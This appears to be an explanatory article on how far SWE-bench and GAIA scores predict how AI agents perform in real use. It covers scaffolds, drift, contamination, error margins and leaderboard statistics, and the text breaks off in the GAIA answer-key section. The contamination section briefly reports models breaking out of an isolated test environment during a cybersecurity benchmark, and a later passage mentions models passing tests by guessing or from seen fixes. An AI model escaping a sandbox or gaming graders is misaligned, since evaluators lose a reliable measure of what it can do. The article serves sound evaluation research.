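# SWE-bench and GAIA: how far benchmark scores predict the performance of AI agents in use

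## Benchmarks, deployed agents and drift: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it work towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking the results. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported faults in real software, and GAIA tests whether it can answer questions that call for web search, files and other tools. Companies compare benchmark scores when they choose an agent to deploy, or put to work for real users. Researchers plot the scores over time to judge how fast AI is improving. Both practices assume that an agent with a high score will also do well, and keep doing well, at the work people give it.

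### One task from request to verdict

The model is the trained network at the centre of an agent. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open files or run programs without other software. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that supplies those abilities. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

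The prompt therefore grows with every step, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Other scaffolds handle the limit differently, and these choices affect how well the agent does on long tasks.

In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an example of its agent working through a SWE-bench task. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but the example still represents the test fairly. The agent had a small scaffold, consisting of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. It received a fault report from a software project and a copy of the code from just before the project's developers fixed the fault. It looked through the folders, then wrote and ran a short script to reproduce the fault,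 which failed as the report described. Then it changed the source code and ran the script again to check the change. It submitted its solution after 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 turns, and some runs ended only because the context window was full.

A grader is the automatic procedure that marks an agent's output as passed or failed. In SWE-bench, it runs tests that the project's own developers wrote for the original fix. The agent never sees these tests. In the published example, the agent's output passed them, so the task counted as passed. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader accepts, so 375 passes on 500 tasks is a pass rate of 75%.

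The agent's closing message does not count towards the verdict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders also make mistakes. In its SWE-bench runs, Anthropic found solutions that fixed the fault but failed the hidden tests, and failures caused by a badly installed test environment. The research group Epoch AI also runs the benchmark. The prompt described in its *SWE-bench Verified* forbids the model to modify the tests, because a sensible reorganisation of the code, such as renaming a function, can fail the original tests.

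### Why a score belongs to a model and scaffold together

An agent's benchmark score measures a particular model in a particular scaffold, though news reports usually attribute it to the model alone. Changing only the scaffold can change the score a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected as solvable and fairly tested. Devstral-2, a coding model from the company Mistral, solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model trained in the scaffold with more features, solved 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in the other. A buyer who saw only the results from the minimal scaffold would think Devstral-2 was twice as good, although the two models performed about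 equally in the other scaffold.

One reasonable response is to hold the scaffold constant. The maintainers of SWE-bench do this in a separate comparison, running every model in the same bare command-line loop, while their full leaderboard ranks whole systems of any design. The other is to test the combination as a whole and report it in full, though publishers of scores mostly give only the model and the score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five things that together determine a score: the model, the scaffold, the effort allowed (such as the number of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write), the sample of tasks, and whether the answers had leaked.

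A published score applies to a company's deployed agent only to the extent that the company's set-up resembles the tested one. An agent changes, even if the model stays the same, when it has a tighter token budget, other tools or a different prompt.

### The release-day gap and drift

Suppose an agent passes 75% of a benchmark's tasks. A software company adopts it, and on the first day it resolves 55% of the faults that the company's engineers assign to it. Six months later it resolves 45%. The benchmark score overestimated the agent's first-day performance by 20 points, and its performance fell by a further 10 points after release.

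The 20-point difference is a release-day gap, a mismatch between the test and the work. The benchmark's tasks may be easier or more clearly worded than the company's, its grader may accept code that an engineer would reject, or the agent may have seen the answers before. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal from external validity. A score has internal validity if it accurately reflects the ability the benchmark's designers meant to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to the setting where people will use the agent. A score can have internal validity but lack external validity for a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark's tasks. Better tasks and graders can narrow the release-day gap before anyone deploys the agent.

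The later 10 points are drift, a change over time in a deployed agent's behaviour or success. No score taken before release can show it, however good the test, because the events that cause it have not yet happened. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, calls a single benchmark score "a point-in-time snapshot". Drift has five main sources:

- The provider updates the model. A company that reaches a model over the internet may get a new version without having asked for one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore advises evaluators to pin the model version, or to record that the provider offers no way of doing so.
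- Someone changes the prompt or the settings. The scaffold's standing instructions, its handling of long histories and the amount of reasoning it allows are all open to revision, and a change that helps one kind of task can harm another.
- The machines and software that serve the model develop faults. Anthropic has published a technical report on three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Heavy load can have a similar effect. Pandey describes a decision system with a time limit of 100 to 150 milliseconds which, when other services slowed down, skipped part of its input to stay within the limit. Its speed and error figures remained normal while its decisions got worse.
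- Tools and websites change. The external servers that offer tools to an agent can alter their list of tools in the middle of a conversation, as Bolin notes, and a web page that held the right answer in spring may hold another by autumn. In another of Pandey's cases a customer-profile service began to time out and returned old or default values in the correct format. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, and the system logs showed no failure.
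- Users ask for different things. As people come to trust an agent they may give it harder or vaguer work. Its success rate then falls although no part of the agent has changed.

Pandey's cases come from observation of large automated decision systems, not from a controlled study of coding or research agents. They show how such failures can stay hidden, but not how common the failures are.

Teams can catch some of this by running a fixed set of tasks repeatedly. Anthropic recommends keeping tasks that an agent already passes nearly every time, so that a fall in the pass rate signals a fault. These tests can detect a change in the model, prompt or server, but not a change in what users ask for, because the tasks stay the same. They detect a changed website only if they use the live web.

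### Three strengths of prediction

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the work the test stands for. The term can cover both weak and strong claims.

The strongest claim is that an agent that passes 75% of the benchmark will succeed on about 75% of comparable real tasks. A manager who has to decide how many engineers should check an agent's work needs this kind of forecast. A weaker claim is that if agent A scores above agent B, A will also do better in use, whatever their actual success rates. That is enough for choosing between products. The weakest claim is that agents that score much higher than those of a year ago are also more useful. A benchmark can reflect this progress and still not show which of two agents released in the same month is better.

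The ranking of agents can be easier to predict than their scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used results from eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, to try to predict each agent's full score from its results on a subset of the tasks. One measure of success was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction of the scores and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average. With the best choice of tasks, R² was 0.90 when one agent was held back from the data, but fell to 0.65 when the agents being predicted ran in a scaffold that the data did not include. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout. Even in the hardest case, about 90% of pairs of agents were predicted in the right order. However, predicting a full benchmark score from part of the same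 benchmark is a much smaller extrapolation than predicting workplace performance from a benchmark.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes to define predictive validity as the correlation between how agents rank on a test and how they rank on tasks outside it. The paper reports a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, and the organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again in a hidden evaluation. For the 20 entries compared on planning, the two rankings correlated at 0.69, so the order held fairly well, although the average score fell by 11.3 points. For the 13 compared on execution, the correlation was −0.13. With so few entries, the true value could lie between about −0.64 and +0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat the figure as only suggestive.

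Direction is the easiest of the three to predict, but the prediction can still be wrong. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Agents very likely became more useful for fixing software in that time. Yet *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that one narrow kind of failure can severely limit an agent's usefulness even as its overall score keeps rising. For example, an agent that fixes more and more faults but cannot operate a company's release system may save that company little work.

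### Contamination

Contamination is the exposure of a model or agent to a benchmark's tasks or answers, which may be in the training data or on the web. It can make a score too high to predict performance in use, because an agent can't draw on a published fix for a fault that a user has just reported.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of contamination through training. The training data may contain the task itself, verbatim or paraphrased. They may contain the documents on which the task is based. They may report the outcome of an event that the task asks the model to predict. Or they may include so many similar tasks that the model can follow a template instead of doing the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Keeping the test set secret prevents only direct exposure to the task. A secret set of questions about published medical cases, for example, is still contaminated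 if the model has trained on the case reports.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. The test machine's copy of a software project may include the later fix in its version history, or a web search may turn up the benchmark with its answers. In rare cases, the agent breaks out of its isolated test environment. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models did this during a cybersecurity benchmark, though accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. This kind of contamination depends on what an agent does in a particular run, so a benchmark's designers cannot rule it out in advance. The people who run the test have to restrict the agent's access and read the record of its steps.

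Contamination can change agents' rankings as well as their scores. If one developer's training data contained the answers and another's did not, the gap between their agents' scores is partly due to that difference in training data.

### How much of a score is chance

Even a clean and well-graded benchmark gives only an estimate, because another set of tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger population of possible tasks. If p is the pass rate as a fraction and n the number of tasks, each attempted once, the standard error of the pass rate is

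SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a pass rate of 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/500) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 3.8 points here, so the score is compatible with a true rate from roughly 71% to 79%. The margin is much wider on smaller tests. At the same pass rate, it is 6.6 points either way on the 165 GAIA questions in Ndzomga's data and 12 points on the 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified in those data.

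The formula combines random variation from two sources, the choice of tasks in the benchmark and the agent's performance on each task in a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues isolated the variation between runs by giving each agent the same 500 tasks ten times. Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold scored between 61.8% and 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the 2.2 points that the formula gives for its average score. Across all their set-ups, a single agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging several runs reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks.

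The difference between two agents' scores has its own margin of error. If the agents took separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of one score. Agents on a leaderboard usually face the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises both scores and some of the noise cancels out. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of a difference is roughly that of a single agent's score. At pass rates around 75%, a lead of less than about 4 points in single runs could therefore easily be luck.

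These margins are likely to be too narrow. Miller's basic formula assumes independent tasks, but related tasks, such as several faults from one software project, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

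The assumption of random draws matters even more. The SWE-bench Verified tasks come from popular projects in one programming language, Python, and are not a random sample of the world's software work. Jarmak points out that more runs can narrow the uncertainty around the wrong population. Ten times as many Python tasks would cut the standard error in the example from 1.9 points to 0.6, but a company that writes mostly Java would learn little more about how the agent will do on its own code.

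## SWE-bench: how it is built, scored and ranked

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real bugs and feature requests that the developers of public software projects had already resolved. It pairs each one with the developers' code change and the tests they wrote. This avoided the need to write new questions and answers, but limited the benchmark to work that had left both a code change and tests.

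### From 93,139 code changes to 2,294 tasks

GitHub is a website where developers share code and work on it together. Users report faults there by opening issues. A developer with a solution opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept, or merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that named an issue they resolved, and that changed the project's test files.

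Next, the researchers installed the project for each candidate as it stood before the fix and ran the tests from the pull request. Then they applied the fix and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if the installation worked and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called a function that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. About one candidate in five survived, leaving 2,294 tasks.

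Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 850 tasks, or 37% of the total. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has 386, and Flask, the smallest contributor, has 11. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The gold patch, which is the original developers' fix, changes an average of 33 lines.

### Two sets of hidden tests

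The agent submits its solution as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The grader takes a clean copy of the code from before the developers' fix, installs it, adds the developers' test files and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries to correct its formatting. If it still does not apply, the grader scores the task as failed. Once the patch applies, the grader runs the tests.

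Each task has two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. A typical task has one or two fail-to-pass tests and about 50 pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

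The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature tested elsewhere. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites research in which some accepted patches failed once the project's whole test suite ran. The tests also don't measure how readable or efficient the code is. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that passing tests could not guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough and harder to read than human ones.

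### One task: django__django-11451

Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported a small inefficiency in how Django handles logins. The function in the title checks a username and password against the database. It did this even when one of them was missing, which can happen on a site with several login methods when a user logs in with another. Django then searched for a user with no username, who cannot exist, and ran its password hasher, which takes a lot of computing time.

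The issue contains the relevant code and suggests a fix, which is to return immediately if either value is missing. This skips the hasher, which Django runs even for unknown usernames so that an attacker cannot tell from the response time whether an account exists. Augustin argued that this precaution did not matter between different login methods, because their timings differ anyway. Django's developers made the change in pull request 11451, which gives the task its number.

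OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the gold patch. It adds two lines:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The position of these lines matters because some sites use an email address as the username. The function therefore first looks for the username under whatever label the site has chosen, and the gold patch puts the new check after that step.

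Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of the test file from the later Django 4.2, has examples of both kinds of check. One test tries to log in with no details, with only a username and with only a password, and checks that Django makes no database query and never runs the hasher. The old code would fail this test, and the two added lines are enough to pass it. Another test logs a user in by email address. If an agent put the same two lines at the top of the function, the first test would still pass, but the email login would fail because the function would return before it found the address. A third test covers the precaution about response times by checking that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not the username exists.

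The hard part of this task is finding the right place in a large codebase, since the issue gives the fix almost word for word. Some researchers count such suggestions as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree, because many open-source projects ask people to suggest a fix when they report a fault. Their point holds for projects like Django, whose users are programmers, but less well for a company whose customers write only that the login page is slow. An agent's success on this task is weak evidence of how it would handle such a complaint.

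### The selection of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the 2,294 tasks were nearly impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task whose hidden test required a warning message with exact wording. The developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the agent could not see.

To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, chosen at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for two defects: an issue too vague to act on, and tests that could reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded the task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either defect, or reported another major problem. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because of their tests. OpenAI then selected 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer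 more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Selecting tasks for Verified removed impossible ones but also made the mix easier, as the share of tasks estimated to take more than an hour fell from about 22% to 9%. When OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty band, they still rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, so the easier mix explains only part of the increase.

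The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain compared these estimates with the size of the gold patches:

| Estimated time | Tasks in Verified | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given |

The time estimates may be too low. The evaluation group METR had engineers make four of the fixes rated under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, but using these estimates to convert a score into hours of saved work may understate the savings.

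Verified is also narrower than the full set. Five projects provide over 80% of its tasks. Django's share rises to nearly half, so an agent that improved by 10 points on Django alone would gain almost 5 points overall. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are reorganisations of existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain attribute the dominance of small fixes to how the tasks were selected. Pull requests that come with tests tend to repair isolated faults, and the reviewers then removed vaguely described tasks that an engineer with more background might have solved. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that an agent can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own, but not evidence that it can design a system or work out what a vague request means.

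### Scores from 2023 to June 2026

In the first SWE-bench tests, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files that a search program had picked by matching words. The model had to write its patch in one attempt, so it was hardly acting as an agent. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the problem was the search, which at one common size limit missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when given exactly the files that the gold patch changed, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

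Scores rose quickly once models could look through the code and run commands. The official SWE-bench site records two of the milestones, and the later figures come from laboratories' own documents. The result for Claude Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. R&D World (2026) reproduces the card's scores.

| Date | System | Task set | Pass rate |
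|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with file search | Full set | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | Full set | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in the Agentless scaffold | Verified | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python | Verified | 65% |
| February 2026 | Best result at the time, according to OpenAI | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% |

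These figures are not directly comparable. The task set changes between the second and third rows, and that change alone doubled GPT-4o's best score. Scaffolds and effort settings also changed. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June figures are averages of five attempts at the model's highest effort setting, which many users would find too slow or expensive for everyday work. The number of tasks varies too. Epoch AI's SWE-bench documentation notes that the published score for GPT-5 covered 477 tasks and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489, because some tasks would not run properly on the developers' machines. Epoch AI uses 484 and estimates that its omissions hardly affect the results. Its scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, so comparing results from before and after the upgrade would overstate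 the models' progress.

The same system card gives 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, and an earlier one gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the numbers inside a model that are set by training, but Fable 5 hands a task over to Opus 4.8 when a safety filter intervenes. The half-point difference between their scores, about two or three tasks, therefore doesn't indicate a more capable underlying model. OpenAI published no Verified score for GPT-5.5. It had stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination, so buyers have since had no official figures for comparing the two companies' newest models on Verified.

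A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 tasks. In 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks (25 to 50) were flawed. If they were right, the best models now pass some tasks they should not be able to solve from the issue alone, either because they guess what the tests require or because they have seen the fix.

On 30 July 2026, the top two entries on the public leaderboard had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2% (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Have Converged*). This was 16 points below Anthropic's figures from the month before, so the leaderboard did not show the current state of the art. Teams enter it voluntarily, and the entries in the paper's analysis dated from 2023 to 2025.

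### One model, nine scaffolds

Liu and colleagues could analyse 254 leaderboard entries without running any agents because the maintainers publish each entry's result on every task. Of these, 134 were for Verified, 84 for Lite (a selection of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run), 24 for the full set and 12 for a version whose issues include images.

In their data, the scaffold can strongly affect a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet's total varied by 99 tasks across eight scaffolds, and GPT-4o's by 78 across six. By comparison, 8.8 points separated the first entry on the leaderboard from the thirtieth.

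Scaffolds differ enough to make such ranges plausible. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 of them. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps: finding the faulty code, writing several repairs and ranking them. Moatless Tools explores a tree of actions, chosen from 37 types, and can return to an earlier branch when one goes badly. Seven of the 13 mainly use a simple loop like that of Codex, though most combine several methods. Small details also matter. For example, SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks each edit for errors. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, and each such failure made them fail the task.

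Still, the scaffold is not the only cause of the 29.8 points. Teams choose their model and scaffold together, and some put in more work or have better access to a model than others. Scaffolds also change over time. Five combinations of model and scaffold appeared on the leaderboard more than once, and their scores typically varied by 5.4 points between entries. At the extreme, three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same scaffold name solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. A controlled experiment would run the same scaffolds with the same models under equal conditions, as Bjarnason and colleagues did on a small scale.

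In the leaderboard data, the number of points a scaffold adds depends on the model, so a buyer cannot correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount. The scaffold epam-ai-run led SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The ranking of Agentless and epam-ai-run reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine comparisons of this kind, and in six the effect of the scaffold depended significantly on the model. They advise companies to test a model in the scaffold they will use. It is hard to rely on the leaderboard instead, because only 61 of the 134 Verified entries identify a single model in a usable form.

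### The 164 tasks that separate the top ten

A task helps to rank two agents only if one passes it and the other fails. Liu and colleagues counted how many tasks still did so as they narrowed the comparison to the leading entries on Verified:

| Agents compared | Passed by all | Failed by all | Tasks that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
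| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their order depends on the other 164. The top two tie because each solved 18 tasks that the other did not.

The leading agents solved mostly the same tasks and showed little sign of different strengths, such as one being better at Django and another at mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared every pair of the 16 agents that solved at least 370 tasks, calculating the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. The median was 93.5%, compared with 77.4% if each agent's successes had been spread over the tasks at random. Running both of the top two agents and always choosing the right patch would solve 414 tasks instead of 396.

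Difficulty explains much of the overlap. Developers in the 2024 review rated 49% of the 285 shared successes as fixes of under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51 shared failures. They rated a third of the shared failures at more than an hour. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty tasks are not the main reason why the agents agree. But about seven of the shared failures looked like quick fixes to the reviewers, and faulty tests may be why all ten agents failed them. If the models had memorised older fixes, more of the top ten agents might have solved the older tasks. The age of a task made no detectable difference, but age is only a rough indicator of contamination.

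### A gap of one task

Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard have attempted the same 500 tasks, so McNemar's test can compare them task by task. It uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Let b be the number that only the first agent passed and c the number that only the second passed. If the agents were equally good, each of these b + c tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore calculates the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c. By convention, the difference is significant if this probability is less than 5%.

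In the top thirty on Verified, the median gap between neighbours was one task and the median number of disagreements was 61. In a typical case, then, one agent wins 31 of the disputed tasks and the other 30. No split of 61 could be more even, so the result gives no reason to think that either agent is better. For larger numbers, the difference is significant at roughly

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

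With 61 disagreements, the right-hand side is 15.3. The gap must be odd because 61 is odd, and the exact test is slightly stricter than the formula, so the better agent would need to win by 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points.

None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty came close to a statistically significant difference. Even for the most clearly separated pair, a gap at least that large would occur more than half the time if the two agents were equally good. Agents two to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

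The lack of a significant difference between two agents does not prove that they are equally good, and 194 of the 435 possible pairs among the top thirty did differ significantly. About 20 pairs would do so by chance even if all the agents were equally good. After a correction for the number of tests, 41 pairs still differed significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing groups instead of ranks. One simple rule put eight agents, which solved 382 to 396 tasks, in the first group, twelve in the second and ten in the third. With the correction, the rule gave only two groups.

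Dropping the tasks on which the leaders agree would not help to separate neighbouring agents. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no neighbours differed significantly, because McNemar's test already uses only the tasks on which two agents disagree. Adding tasks of the same kind would help only if there were impractically many. Among the top ten neighbouring pairs, excluding two exact ties, the typical gap would need about 26,000 tasks to become significant. About 900 could be enough if the disagreements favoured one agent by 60 to 40.

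The real uncertainty is larger still, because each entry is a single run and the test doesn't account for variation between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent repeatedly, its best and worst runs differed by up to 6 percentage points, or 30 tasks. Most entries in the first and second groups are within 6 points of each other.

### Agents further apart

The same benchmark separates agents well when they differ more. The 134 Verified entries solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 tasks, and 468 of the tasks distinguish at least some of the entries. Liu and colleagues also calculated KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that is close to 1 when different tasks tend to put the test-takers in the same order. It was 0.994 for all 134 entries and 0.940 for the top fifty, but only 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. A common rule of thumb is that a test should reach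 0.90 before anyone uses it to make decisions about individuals.

The full set of 2,294 tasks gives a similar result. Its 24 entries scored between 0.2% and 52.6%. The median gap between neighbouring entries was 42 tasks, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly on McNemar's test. With gaps this wide, a buyer can trust much of the order, at least for Python bug fixes. At the top of Verified, price and speed are better reasons to choose an agent than a difference of a few tasks.

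## GAIA: how it is built and scored, and the problem of public answers

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released GAIA (General AI Assistants) in November 2023. SWE-bench reuses problems that developers had already solved, but GAIA's creators and paid annotators wrote all 466 questions from scratch. The mix of questions therefore reflects their idea of what people ask an assistant to do.

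### Simple questions that take a lot of work

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions that people find easy but tedious, while many other benchmark designers that year were looking for problems that were hard even for experts. Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. An agent has to carry out a long series of actions without a mistake to reach the answer, but the answer is quick to check.

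The annotators started from sources that were likely to last, such as Wikipedia, and often combined several. They had to make sure the answer did not already appear in plain text on the internet. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a picture or a sound recording. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 questions, 68% passed this check as written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Writing and checking a question took about two hours of work.

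The questions fall into three levels, depending on how many steps and tools the annotators needed. The table includes the original results for people and for GPT-4 with plugins, which were add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation.

| Level | Questions | Typical solution | People, 2023 | Average time for people | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and 5 steps | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
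| 2 | 245 | Several tools, about 5 to 10 steps | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of tools and steps | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |

Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins about 15%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the human score leaves out questions on which neither of the two checkers agreed with the question's author, and the researchers picked GPT-4's plugins by hand to suit each question. AutoGPT, an early agent that chose its own tools, solved 14.4% of Level 1 questions and almost none at higher levels. Typing the question into a search engine and reading the first page of results gave the answer to 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none at Level 2.

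### One question from search to verdict

One Level 1 question asks about a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. The agent has to find how many people actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator took eight minutes and recorded these steps:

1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
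3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Choose the clinical trials section.
5. Open the trial on *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that its dates match.
7. Open the table view.
8. Scroll to the actual enrolment and note the number, 90.

Eight steps are more than the usual limit for Level 1, but Mialon and colleagues treat the limits as rough guides.

An agent gets each question with a standard prompt, which tells it to end with a final answer in a fixed format and to leave out units unless the question asks for them. The grader compares this answer with the stored one and ignores small differences in form, so "Orange, White" matches "orange, white". For the clinical trial question, "90" is enough.

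An agent that found the right page therefore gets the same credit as one that misread another trial with 90 patients. Someone who needs the number for a report would want a link to check it, but the grader gives no credit for citing a source. Mialon and colleagues left grading the steps an agent takes for later work, because many sequences of steps can lead to the correct answer.

GAIA's scores also do not account for cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton University project, recorded the cost of running 14 models in two scaffolds on GAIA's 165 public questions. At high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4 answered 107 questions correctly for $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 for $122. The same Claude 3.7 Sonnet setting scored 64.2% in one scaffold and 35.8% in the other, according to the project's web page, *GAIA Benchmark*.

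### Scores in 2026

On 3 June 2026 an agent from CustomGPT.ai scored 93.36% on GAIA's private test set, and it still led the official leaderboard on 28 July. According to the company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the agent answered 281 of 301 questions correctly. The 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points either way, so the agent's score is not clearly above the human score of 92%.

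CustomGPT.ai used Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI models where they helped, without training a model of its own. Its scaffold checked every action and tried up to seven ways of fetching a web page. Other leading agents also combine models. In April 2026 Steel.dev, which compiles agent results, listed Alibaba Cloud's agent first with a score of 92.36%. That agent used models from six developers. Steel.dev warns that readers usually cannot attribute a top GAIA score to a single model.

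A company that plans to deploy one model in a simple scaffold should therefore expect a lower score. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (August 2026), a research agent scored 81.2% on the public questions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 61.8% with the much older GPT-4o.

The leaderboard also favours best results over typical ones. The GAIA team says it reports averages in its paper where possible, but only the best run on the leaderboard. Other teams enter successive versions of their agents. Steel.dev's list has four from JoinAI, and CustomGPT.ai's winning entry is called "v22". Repeated attempts raise scores partly through real improvement and partly through luck. Only three questions separate the June leader from Alibaba Cloud's agent, so their order could easily be due to luck.

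### Public answers and private answers

GAIA's creators published the answers to 165 questions, the validation set, so that developers could test their agents. They kept the answers to the other 301, the test set, private. (The 2023 paper gives the split as 166 and 300.)

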